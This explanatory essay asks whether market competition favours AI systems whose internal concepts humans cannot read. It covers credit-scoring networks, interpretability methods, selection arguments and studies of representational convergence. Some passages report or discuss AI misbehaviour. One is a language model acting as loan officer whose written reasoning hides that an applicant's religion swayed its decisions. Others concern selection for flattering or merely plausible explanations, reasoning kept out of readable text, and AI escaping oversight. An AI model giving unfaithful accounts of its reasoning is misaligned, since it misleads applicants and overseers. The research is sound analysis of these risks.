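# Will competition select for AI systems whose internal concepts humans cannot read?

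## What does it mean for people to read an AI system's concepts?

The legibility of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how well people can tell, from its internals or its written reasoning, which concepts it uses and how. A traditional credit scorecard is highly legible because it adds points for late payments and short credit histories, and a clerk can check the sum by hand. A large neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, turns the same records into thousands of unlabelled numbers. Companies and armed forces choose between AI systems by performance, price, speed and risk, and legibility can help or hurt a system on any of these. Whether competition will favour systems that people cannot read depends on the combined effect.

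### How a network turns transactions into numbers

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, estimates its customers' credit risk with a neural network called nuFormer. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes how software first breaks each card payment or transfer into tokens, the network's small units of input. One token shows whether money came in or went out, another places the amount in one of 21 ranges, three more give the month, day and weekday, and the rest spell out the text description. A transaction takes about 14 tokens and the network can take in up to 2,048 at once, so it covers roughly 150 transactions per customer.

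A lookup table then replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers (1,024 of them in the larger version of the model). Twenty-four layers of arithmetic follow, each mixing information from earlier tokens into later ones, so that the last token's vector comes to summarise the whole history. A small final network combines that vector with other facts about the customer and produces a single score, the estimated risk that the customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later.

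The model learns this arithmetic from data instead of having engineers write it. The larger model has about 330 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. During training, it predicts the next token in real transaction histories, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The engineers then repeat the process with records of who fell behind on payments.

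### When a pattern of numbers counts as a concept

An internal concept is a pattern in a model's internal numbers that stands for something and affects what the model does. The usual picture is geometric. A vector of 1,024 numbers fixes a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the common view that a feature of the input corresponds to a direction in that space. How far the point lies along the direction shows how strongly the feature is present. If h is the network's vector and v is a vector of length one pointing in the chosen direction, the strength is

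h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h₁₀₂₄v₁₀₂₄.

Hypothetically, nuFormer might have a direction for irregular income. Customers with a monthly salary would score low along it, and freelancers would score high.

It is uncertain how much of a network this picture covers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates the weak claim that networks encode some features approximately as directions from the strong claim that they encode all or nearly all features that way. Some features take other shapes, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found weekdays and months arranged in circles inside language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that any such claim is well defined only for a particular model, place in that model, definition of the feature and set of test data, so "the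 loan model has a concept of irregular income" is shorthand for a much narrower claim.

Correlation alone does not show that a network has a concept. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three tests from Jacqueline Harding's work on representation in language models. Applied to a network that scores customers, the information test requires that an observer can tell from the network's internal numbers who has irregular income. The use test requires that the network's predictions get worse when researchers erase that information. The misrepresentation test requires that researchers can make the network treat a salaried customer as a freelancer by inserting the pattern for irregular income into that customer's vector. Only the second and third tests would catch a case where the numbers correlate with, say, a customer's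 home region but the region has no effect on the score.

None of these tests requires a concept to have a human name, and neither does training. Gradient descent reduces prediction error, so it tends to keep patterns that help, whether or not anyone has a name for them. Pierucci and colleagues make the same point about architecture, noting that the theorems on what neural networks can compute require conditions such as continuity but not human intelligibility. They still expect a large overlap between language models' concepts and human ones, because these models train mostly on human writing. Training on payment records probably pushes a network less toward human concepts, since much of the input is amounts and dates.

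### Four ways to inspect a loan decision

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant and an inspector wants to know why. The bank may have built its model from parts that people named in advance. It may have a network that specialists can examine after training, or a language model that writes out its reasoning. Or the inspector may only be able to try inputs and watch the results. People often call all four "transparency", but they give the inspector quite different information.

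Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a loan model entirely from named parts. They sorted 23 facts from credit-bureau records into ten groups, or subscales, with names such as Delinquency and Trade Open Time. Each subscale adds up points and converts them into its own probability of default. The model then combines the ten probabilities into a final one:

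r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

Here r₁ to r₁₀ are the subscale probabilities, the α values are their weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. An inspector can redo every step. For example, an applicant whose bureau risk estimate is 33 gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points for that estimate. For one demonstration applicant, with a predicted default risk of 95.2%, the largest contributions come from Delinquency (1.973) and Trade Open Time (1.947). Such contributions are the actual reasons for the score, because the model contains no other computation.

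Developers can build neural networks on the same principle. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network in which one stage scores the input on concepts that people chose beforehand, and a second stage predicts the answer from those scores alone. An end-to-end system, by contrast, is a single network trained from raw input to final output, with no intermediate stages specified by people. The concept labels are good evidence of what the scores measure, but they don't guarantee it. When developers train both stages together, the network can adjust its version of a concept to improve the final answer, so the score labelled "irregular income" may come to measure something slightly different.

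Reading a network without labelled parts requires interpretability tools, which are methods for finding out what a trained network's internals represent and do. For example, in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), researchers posed loan questions to Mistral v0.3, an open language model, and measured how strongly the numbers in each layer registered race. The signal peaked at the name of the applicant's university when it was Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young. An inspector would learn from this that the network treats a university as a sign of race, which the loan application would not reveal. The peak passes the information test, but showing that race changes the decision would require altering the signal and checking whether approvals change. The researchers also found this signal because they were specifically looking for race.

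Language models can also produce a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. This is by far the easiest material to read, though nuFormer doesn't produce it, and it is still an output like any other. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran seven language models on loan, hiring and admissions decisions, changing one detail of an application at a time. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the loan officer, a sentence about the applicant's religion flipped some decisions. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one and said good credit outweighed the same ratio in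 the other, though an inspector reading either explanation alone would have found it sensible.

The written reasoning still disclosed a good deal. Of the pairs of model and concept that did not count as hidden biases, 83% were excluded because the model had openly cited the concept. But a reader cannot tell from a chain of thought alone what it leaves out. Some steps may never be written down, since a model can also do multi-step reasoning in its internal numbers, which researchers call latent reasoning or neuralese.

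Arcuschin and colleagues found the religion effect by testing the model, without access to its internals. Tests can also give reassuring results. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes giving Google's open model Gemma 3 mortgage applications with typically Black and typically White names at a range of credit scores. Approvals rose with the credit score and did not differ significantly by race. An inspector can learn from this result how the model behaves on similar inputs, but not whether it encodes race or would act on it if the application were worded differently. Tests also cover only what somebody thought to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues broadened the range by having a language model propose what to vary, but each proposal was still something that can be put into words.

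### Unread concepts and alien concepts

When an inspector finds a pattern without a name, the pattern may match a familiar idea that nobody has yet connected with it. Or it may be an alien concept, one that matches no human concept and no short combination of human concepts.

nuFormer almost certainly contains unread concepts of the familiar sort. Its engineers used to supply the credit model with hand-made features such as average spending over a given period. Once the network was learning from raw transactions, they found they could remove 90% of the hand-made transaction features it had made redundant, with no loss of performance. The network evidently recovers much of the same information, and the labels are what disappeared. An alien concept in the same model would be something like a pattern of timing, amounts and merchants across a hundred payments that predicts default reliably, and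 that no analyst could describe in less than a long list of cases.

The best-known candidates for concepts that humans lack come from games. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) discusses move 37 of the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues hold that the general idea behind it is still not understood. They contrast it with work on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to chess players and taught them to four top grandmasters. Because people can learn concepts that had no human counterpart, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a stricter line and reserve the word "alien" for concepts that people cannot grasp even with effort and good explanations.

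Nobody has shown how common alien concepts are. Pierucci and colleagues offer a counting argument: a network with N possible internal states has 2^N ways of dividing those states into two groups, far more than people could ever describe. They acknowledge that nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and that no network uses them, so the argument shows little more than that alien concepts are possible. Their other argument is stronger. Most interpretability tools search for concepts people already have, so finding many familiar concepts is little evidence about what other concepts a network contains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite conjecture, that people can understand everything important in such systems, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They leave arguing for it to later work.

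The distinction determines which problems a bank can fix by spending money. Better tools and more analysts will reduce the number of unread concepts, but they may achieve only what Pierucci and colleagues call identification without interpretation when the concepts are alien. The bank could locate a pattern, measure it and switch it off, and still be unable to tell a refused applicant what it meant.

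### How competition selects among technologies

Selection can act on technologies as well as living things. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies three conditions for selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. Technologies meet all three when designs vary, buyers adopt some more than others, and rivals copy the winners. According to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the population then comes to resemble its most copied members, in business as in biology. Both works also argue that selection will produce selfish or dangerous AI, but the argument about legibility does not depend on that much larger claim. For technologies, selection pressure is the tendency of adoption, funding and copying to spread some designs at the expense of others. *Multi-Agent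 Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also counts gradient descent as a selection pressure, so selection acts on the patterns inside a network as well as on the designs in a market.

Loan models show the process on a small scale. In 2023 Featurespace, a fraud-detection company, published a network trained on raw transaction sequences. Braithwaite and colleagues at Nubank name it as one of two predecessors they tried to improve on by adding text descriptions, a newer architecture and far more data. By 2026 the British financial company Revolut had a model of the same general type, which Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues use for credit scoring and fraud detection in *PRAGMA* (2026). *CADENCE* (2026) lists others at Visa. Similar designs at several firms do not prove copying, since each firm could have independently followed the success of language models, but Nubank's link to Featurespace is documented.

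The Nubank engineers describe the older method as simple and relatively interpretable, but they left it because making features by hand takes a lot of labour and throws away useful information. Nobody involved wanted a model that people cannot read. If lenders choose models by how well they predict default, and the best predictors happen to be hard to read, models across the industry will become harder to read without any lender having considered readability. Readable models would spread in the same way if they predicted best.

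### Legibility cost

Much therefore depends on legibility cost, the performance, speed or money that a developer gives up to keep a system readable. The performance part of this cost is the gap in performance between the best system of any kind and the best system that meets some standard of legibility. In lending, the usual measure of performance is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

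Chen and colleagues measured no loss in performance from using a readable model. On about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, their ten-subscale model reached an AUC of 0.806 and their best neural network reached 0.800, a difference that was not statistically significant. But nuFormer beat Nubank's existing model by a relative 1.25%, which would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81. The data probably explain much of the contrast. Chen and colleagues used 23 facts that a credit bureau had already distilled, which left little for a neural network to learn, while Nubank had 203 million training rows with raw transaction histories.

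The Nubank figure is only a rough measure of how much performance is lost by keeping a model readable. The losing model, a large collection of decision trees using 291 named features, is easier to follow than nuFormer but much harder to follow than a scorecard. nuFormer kept named features too. In a smaller experiment, the named features alone scored 0.96% below the combined system and the raw-transaction network alone scored 2.83% below it, so the least readable option performed worst. Scoring the whole customer base with nuFormer takes about five hours a day on 60 high-end graphics processors, but Nubank judged the gain to be three times that of a typical successful upgrade and moved every customer in one of its markets to the new model.

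## Why would competition favour systems that people cannot read?

Nubank's move to nuFormer was one bank's decision about one model. Getting from decisions like that to a trend across whole markets takes four premises:

1. A system that has to use human concepts performs worse than one that doesn't.
2. Buyers reward measured performance, low prices and speed.
3. The harm from unreadable systems comes late, happens rarely or falls on someone other than the buyer.
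4. Rivals copy what wins.

If all four premises are true, each round of buying and copying leaves the models on the market slightly less readable, even if every buyer would mildly prefer a model they could understand. The premises come from several writers. Most of them were writing about the larger danger that people would lose control of AI altogether, and treated legibility as one part of it.

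### The price of human concepts

The best-known argument that human concepts hold a system back is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which improves at first and then levels off. A method with little built-in knowledge later overtakes the program by using far more computation to search through possibilities or learn from data.

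The main reason is that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to design as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, the available computation grows so much that the added knowledge hardly matters. It can even do harm, because it tends to complicate the program in ways that stop it from benefiting from more computation.

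However, Sutton's lesson is about what people build into a system, not whether they can read the result. One of his examples is IBM's Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It won by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, uses Deep Blue as an example of the transparency that AI used to have, because it had explicit rules that people could inspect and separate components for separate functions. So a program can work without human strategy and still be easy to follow.

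Hendrycks traces the loss of transparency to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Developers first wrote rules, then chose features by hand, then let networks learn the features, and then let them learn without human labels. Sutton recommends two methods, search and learning, and learning is the one that makes systems hard to read. He says that using human knowledge and using more computation "need not run counter to each other", but they conflict in practice because time spent on one is taken from the other. The size of the resulting gap varies a good deal, as it did between the loan models from Nubank and from Chen and colleagues.

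In 2020, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave a different reason to expect that systems people can read will be at a competitive disadvantage. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates it with a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there could train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions and get accurate predictions many days ahead. They could check every prediction against the sky and still not learn why the planets move as they do.

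Christiano calls knowledge like this inaccessible. By his definition, information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model that learns to answer checkable questions happens to provide it as well. For instance, a model might predict what a person will say next by representing what she is thinking. People can check only what she says, so training rewards the model for predicting her words but not for reporting her thoughts.

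He then argues that inaccessible knowledge is worth money. A company that made every decision by comparing two options on an easily measured number would use up everything it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its software. A rival that could take those things into account would beat it. Likewise, a firm that acts on an AI system's judgement only when its staff can verify that judgement will lose to one that acts on all of it.

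Christiano describes a disadvantage for firms that insist on checking, but this doesn't show that the valuable knowledge takes the form of alien concepts. Alice's thoughts are a familiar idea, and the firm just has no way of getting them out of the model. Better interpretability tools would therefore reduce the disadvantage.

### What buyers pay for, and what comes with it

Competition can make illegible systems more common if illegibility tends to accompany the performance people pay for, even though selecting for performance is not the same as selecting for illegibility.

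The Price equation, which Hendrycks describes as the central equation for the evolution of traits, shows when this happens. Give every design in a market a legibility score L and a growth factor w, the number of copies in the next round for each copy in this one. If copying leaves the designs unchanged, then in one round

change in average L = Cov(w, L) ÷ average w.

The covariance, Cov(w, L), is positive if the more legible designs grow faster and negative if they grow more slowly. Suppose half the market uses a fully legible design (L = 1) whose use stays constant (w = 1), and half uses a fully opaque one (L = 0) whose use grows by 5% (w = 1.05). The covariance is then −0.0125, the average growth factor is 1.025, and average legibility falls from 0.5 to 0.488. The formula doesn't include buyers' reasons, so legibility would fall by the same amount whether the opaque design grew faster because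 it was more accurate, cheaper or better marketed.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that produced an effect of this kind. The researchers created markets of twenty agents, each a copy of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own standing instructions, and gave them arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In one market, each token of output cost one unit. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions were an altered copy of a highly profitable survivor's. The agents received no feedback and never learned the rules.

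By round 25, average output had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%, although the rules did not penalise accuracy. The researchers had switched off the model's extended thinking, so agents that wrote less also did less working. Across the 1,751 agents in the study, token use and accuracy correlated at 0.82. Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure legibility, but a person would read the written working to follow the calculation, and agents in this market came to write about half as much text.

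In a second market with the opposite rule, tokens were free and a wrong answer cost 500 units. Accuracy rose to 94% and output to 443 tokens. Selection may not explain the extra length, since output also rose to 383 tokens in control runs where the researchers removed agents at random. Still, output shrank only in the market that charged for tokens but not for mistakes. Real customers would soon abandon an arithmetic service that was wrong nine times out of ten, so that market is a better model of purchases where the customer can't easily check the answer.

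Some buyers will ask for readable models, but this demand creates selection pressure for explanations that satisfy buyers, whether or not they are true. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that competition selects AI systems for satisfying their users, which makes them more likely to flatter people than to dominate them. Hendrycks similarly points out that a product can spread by only appearing useful. Christiano applied the same idea to explanations. If trainers cannot check what a model reports about a person's thoughts, an explanation they find convincing will score as well as a true one. A buyer who pays for readable reasoning may therefore get reasoning that is merely plausible, like the explanations Claude Sonnet 4 gave as a loan officer.

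### Who pays when an unreadable system fails

Competition can favour an unreadable system when its buyer does not bear the full loss from its failures. Suppose an unreadable loan model raises a bank's annual profit from lending by 5%, but has a 2% chance each year of a fault that staff would have caught in a readable model. If the fault would cause a loss equal to three years' profit, the expected loss is 2% × 3, or 6% of a year's profit, so a bank that bears the whole loss should choose the readable model. But if a third of the loss falls on applicants whom the bank wrongly refuses, the bank's own expected loss is only 4%, and the unreadable model is the better purchase for the bank.

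In general, the unreadable model is the better purchase when

g > b + sF.

Here g is the unreadable system's gain in performance, F is the expected loss from its hidden faults, s is the fraction of that loss that the buyer bears, and b is any other value of readability to the buyer, such as faster debugging. If g is 5%, F is 6% and b is zero, the buyer does better with the readable system only when it bears more than five-sixths (about 83%) of the loss.

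Rare failures are also easy to overlook. At a 2% annual risk, about 82% of the banks using the unreadable model would go ten years without a fault. In any comparison of results over that decade, most of them would look better run than their cautious rivals. Hendrycks expects companies to drop human checking for a similar reason. Staff would review a system's output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company would end the review to save money.

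Two works argue that much of the harm will come late or fall on outsiders. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) makes the argument through a fictional story in which technology companies sell software that manages other companies, and firms that automate less fall behind. Over time, a network of automated firms comes to trade mostly within itself. Each firm nominally tries to maximise production, but its real objective is a large, opaque network of parameters that training shaped around whatever had worked in business. The products are cheap and plentiful, so harm is hard to prove in court. By the time the damage is obvious, people depend on the firms too heavily to stop them.

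In one version of the story, which deals with legibility directly, governments require the firms to report what they spend, how the spending serves their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules, attract the automated firms and boom, and the stricter countries either follow or fall behind. Critch uses the variations to argue that competitive pressure leads to the same outcome whichever people or firms take each step. The evidence is weak because it consists of several stories that readers may find easy to imagine. Critch also cites policy research showing that industries sometimes compete to raise safety standards, and that the effects of competition vary by industry.

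*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI systems get better at investment, supply and pricing decisions, companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to companies that hand over control. Employing people brings the costs of minimum wages, safety standards and social security, while AI systems carried few comparable costs at the time of writing. Regulators will find it harder to close this gap because the systems are opaque, and firms can spend their profits on influencing the rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on states, which compete with one another. They add that the people reviewing complex AI decisions may come to depend on more AI to do it.

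Their argument is about oversight, though, which takes people's time whether or not the system is readable. A reviewer can get through more decisions if each comes with an accurate account of its reasons, so firms that want to spend less on oversight might prefer readable systems. This advantage disappears if decisions come too fast for anyone to read the reasons, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to happen at a scale and speed that people cannot follow.

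Philosophers have also questioned whether natural selection is a good model for AI development. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that the evolution of AI looks more like the breeding of farm animals. Natural selection has no foresight, but breeders choose the traits they want, including docility. Companies likewise have some understanding of their products and can anticipate failures. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. The dispute was still going in 2026. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* describes an exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with three biologists and AI scholars who had warned about "evolvable AI".

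Foresight does less to protect legibility than to prevent aggression, because it helps when the people who have it also stand to lose. Farmers breed docile cattle partly because the farmers are the ones who get kicked. A bank can foresee that its model will wrongly refuse some applicants and still buy it, because much of the harm falls on the applicants. The argument about legibility also doesn't require anyone to lack foresight, since Nubank's engineers knew what they were giving up.

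### How quickly a better design spreads

Competitors can copy each other thoroughly. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which gave up Internet Explorer and built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. How fast a winning design spreads depends on how large its advantage is and how common it is to begin with.

Suppose there are two designs, one opaque and one legible, and the opaque one starts with 1% of the market. Its odds are its share divided by its rival's share, or 1/99. If those odds grow by 5% a round, then after n rounds they are

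(1/99) × 1.05ⁿ.

The opaque design has half the market when its odds reach 1, which takes n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds. If its odds grow by 50% a round instead of 5%, it passes half in the twelfth round. Legibility may also bring its own benefit, like the avoided losses in the bank example. If that benefit is 6% a round and the opaque design's is 5%, the opaque design's odds are multiplied by 1.05/1.06 each round, so they shrink by just under 1%.

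| Rounds | Opaque share, odds growing 5% a round | Opaque share, odds growing 50% a round | Opaque share, 5% advantage against a 6% benefit of legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 56.7% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 10.4% | over 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 94 | 49.8% | over 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 150 | 93.8% | over 99.9% | 0.2% |

At a 5% advantage, the opaque design takes more than half of the 94 rounds to get from 1% to 10%. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also finds, in a more general model of AI populations, that selection is slow if the favoured type starts out rare or has only a small advantage. The number of years this takes depends on how often buyers reconsider. If banks review their models every quarter, 94 rounds take more than 23 years, and if they review them every month, under eight. Rounds could become much shorter if AI systems take over the design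 work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns of AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors.

A difference of one percentage point is enough to reverse which design gains market share, but the reversal is slow. If the opaque design already held 99% of the market when legibility began to provide its 6% benefit, the legible design would need about 485 rounds to win back half. Evidence that legibility is an advantage is therefore much more useful before an industry has switched than afterwards.

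The calculation assumes a constant 5% advantage over 94 rounds. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress, and the same kind of objection applies here. A single well-publicised failure or new interpretability tool could turn the advantage into a disadvantage partway through.

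It also treats each design as a fixed package, which is more realistic for animals than for software. Boudry and Friederich note that companies borrow ideas from competitors all the time, so technological lineages mix. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, developers can rewrite and recombine the software components of AI agents almost arbitrarily. A lender could copy a rival's network and add readable parts to it, much as Nubank kept its named features alongside the network. The more easily developers can separate performance from opacity, the closer the covariance in the Price equation gets to zero. Developers can also copy successful tools for reading models.

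Finally, the calculation assumes that all buyers want the same thing. If 30% of buyers bear all the losses from failures and the other 70% bear little of them, legible designs could settle at around 30% of the market instead of vanishing. Hendrycks himself expects individuals, companies and armed forces to want different kinds of AI. The payment rule can also greatly affect how much variety survives competition. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, an average of 5.1 of the twenty original agents still had descendants at the end in the market that fined mistakes, compared with only 1.3 in the market that charged for tokens.

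Buyers who want legibility may still be too few to keep readable designs competitive. Developing AI is expensive, and if most of the money comes from customers who don't care about legibility, most of the research will go into designs that don't offer it. Sutton's remark about time also applies here, since researchers who spend the year improving opaque models are not improving readable ones. The performance gap could then widen with each round of development, until buyers who had good reason to accept a 5% gap in exchange for legibility no longer have good reason to accept a 15% gap.

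### What would have to be true

Competition will favour unreadable systems in a given market only if making a system readable still puts its developer at a disadvantage after developers have looked for easy ways to do it. If a bank can train an unrestricted network and then read it with good tools, it gives up very little for legibility, and Sutton's history of hand-built knowledge doesn't help predict its choice. Competition can favour unread systems even when their concepts are familiar to humans, provided that reading them takes time or money that rivals save.

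The buyer must also save more than it expects to lose. In the bank example, this holds if the bank bears less than 83% of the losses from hidden faults and gets no other benefit from legibility. If faster debugging were worth 1% of annual profit, the threshold would fall to 67%. The advantage must then last. If banks review their models quarterly, a 5% advantage must last for decades, and a 50% advantage for about three years. During that time, courts, regulators and customers must fail to shift the losses back onto the buyer. Buyers who bear their own losses must also be too few or too poor to pay for the continued development of models they can read.

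## Do more capable systems form concepts further from human ones?

If human concepts hold a system back, the most capable systems should have concepts that differ most from people's. Buyers who pay for capability would then also spread those concepts, and better tools for reading models could only partly help. But people may use the concepts they do because those concepts are useful, in which case more capable systems should end up with concepts closer to human ones.

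### Natural abstractions and Olah's curve

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth sets out the more reassuring view in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He argues that for most physical systems, only a small part of the information about them matters to anything far away. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, for example, but a mechanic filling a tyre needs to know little more than the pressure and the temperature. Wentworth holds that people typically use summaries like these as their concepts, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones. On this view, a network that predicts loan defaults would probably form something close to the concept of irregular income, because irregular income affects many of a customer's later payments.

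A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one. Rival schools in science, for example, often describe the same phenomenon with different concepts that are each of some use. The commenter was still fairly optimistic, expecting the human concepts to be among a manageable number of useful ones. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner prove several of Wentworth's theoretical results but criticise the research's progress and methods so far. Proofs can show that a summary with certain properties exists, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks use the same summaries as people.

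Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, expected the overlap with human concepts to grow and then shrink as models became more capable. Evan Hubinger (2019) describes this conjecture in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. In this conjecture, very simple models are easy to read because they have few numbers to interpret. Larger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. Still more capable models can express the full concepts, so they become easier to read again. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He expected models to keep getting more interpretable until they reached about human-level performance. After that, he expected their concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

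Hubinger stressed that this was his own interpretation, though Olah called it "pretty accurate" in a comment on the post. If the curve is right, the covariance in the Price equation changes sign at around human ability. Buyers who pay for capability would get more legible concepts up to that level and less legible ones beyond it. The success of readable concepts in weaker models would then be a poor guide to what happens later.

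The evidence for the curve was thin in 2019. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, noted that image classifiers only appear to have near-human concepts. When researchers search widely for the image that most strongly activates a neuron, they often get something bizarre, which suggests that they don't really know what the neuron represents. Filan also pointed out that a familiar concept can be hard to find, since people understand each other's concepts easily but neuroscientists can't recover them from the wiring of a brain. Hubinger thought the final decline might occur only for people reading without AI assistance.

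### Do capable models become more alike?

Much of the evidence concerns a related question, whether capable models come to resemble one another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do. They hypothesize that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that people perceive only shadows of an ideal reality.

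Two networks can't be compared number by number, because each has its own arbitrary coordinates. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which items each network treats as similar. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and recorded the resulting vectors. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures with the closest vectors. They did the same for its caption, then counted how many items appeared on both lists:

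alignment = average of (number of shared neighbours ÷ 10).

A score of 1 means that all the neighbours are the same in both models. Models with nothing in common would score about 0.01 by chance.

The better a language model predicted text, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models, even though it had learned only from text. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two of every ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

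Models could also converge on concepts that no person has, so agreement between models doesn't show that they agree with people. Some of the evidence does compare models with people. For instance, language models trained only on text arrange colours much as human vision does. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like systems even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

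Huh and colleagues explain convergence mainly by arguing that there are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do one task well. A model that has to describe photographs, translate and answer questions about physics is therefore less likely to represent the world in an unusual way. They add that larger models are better able to find the best solution, and that networks tend towards simple solutions. They acknowledge that this explanation doesn't cover special-purpose systems. A system with a single job may do it more efficiently with shortcuts or with representations that have little to do with reality. Nubank's nuFormer is closer to this kind of system than to a general-purpose language model, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect human concepts in it.

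### What later studies found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some common measures of similarity favour large models. Networks with longer vectors can score as more similar even when their contents are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffled data usually produced.

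They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall arrangement of all the items. The correlation between its scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore agree more about which items are close together, but there is little evidence that they agree more about the overall layout or the distances.

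Even the agreement about neighbours turned out to be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that a collection of 1,024 items contains few close matches. Two models may both pair a picture of a car with the only other car in the collection. With millions of items to choose from, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose and a language model a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but amounts to fewer than one shared neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone doesn't explain the fall.

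Agreement did hold steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the earlier results mostly concern broad categories. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the trend with capability had continued. As recent models improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning, they no longer became more similar to vision models, but the trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

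Broad agreement only partly helps someone trying to read a model. If people and networks differ in the same way as language and vision models do, an inspector could expect to recognise a general category such as self-employed customers. But the inspector might struggle to follow how the model orders customers within that category, and this order could decide which of two similar freelancers gets a loan.

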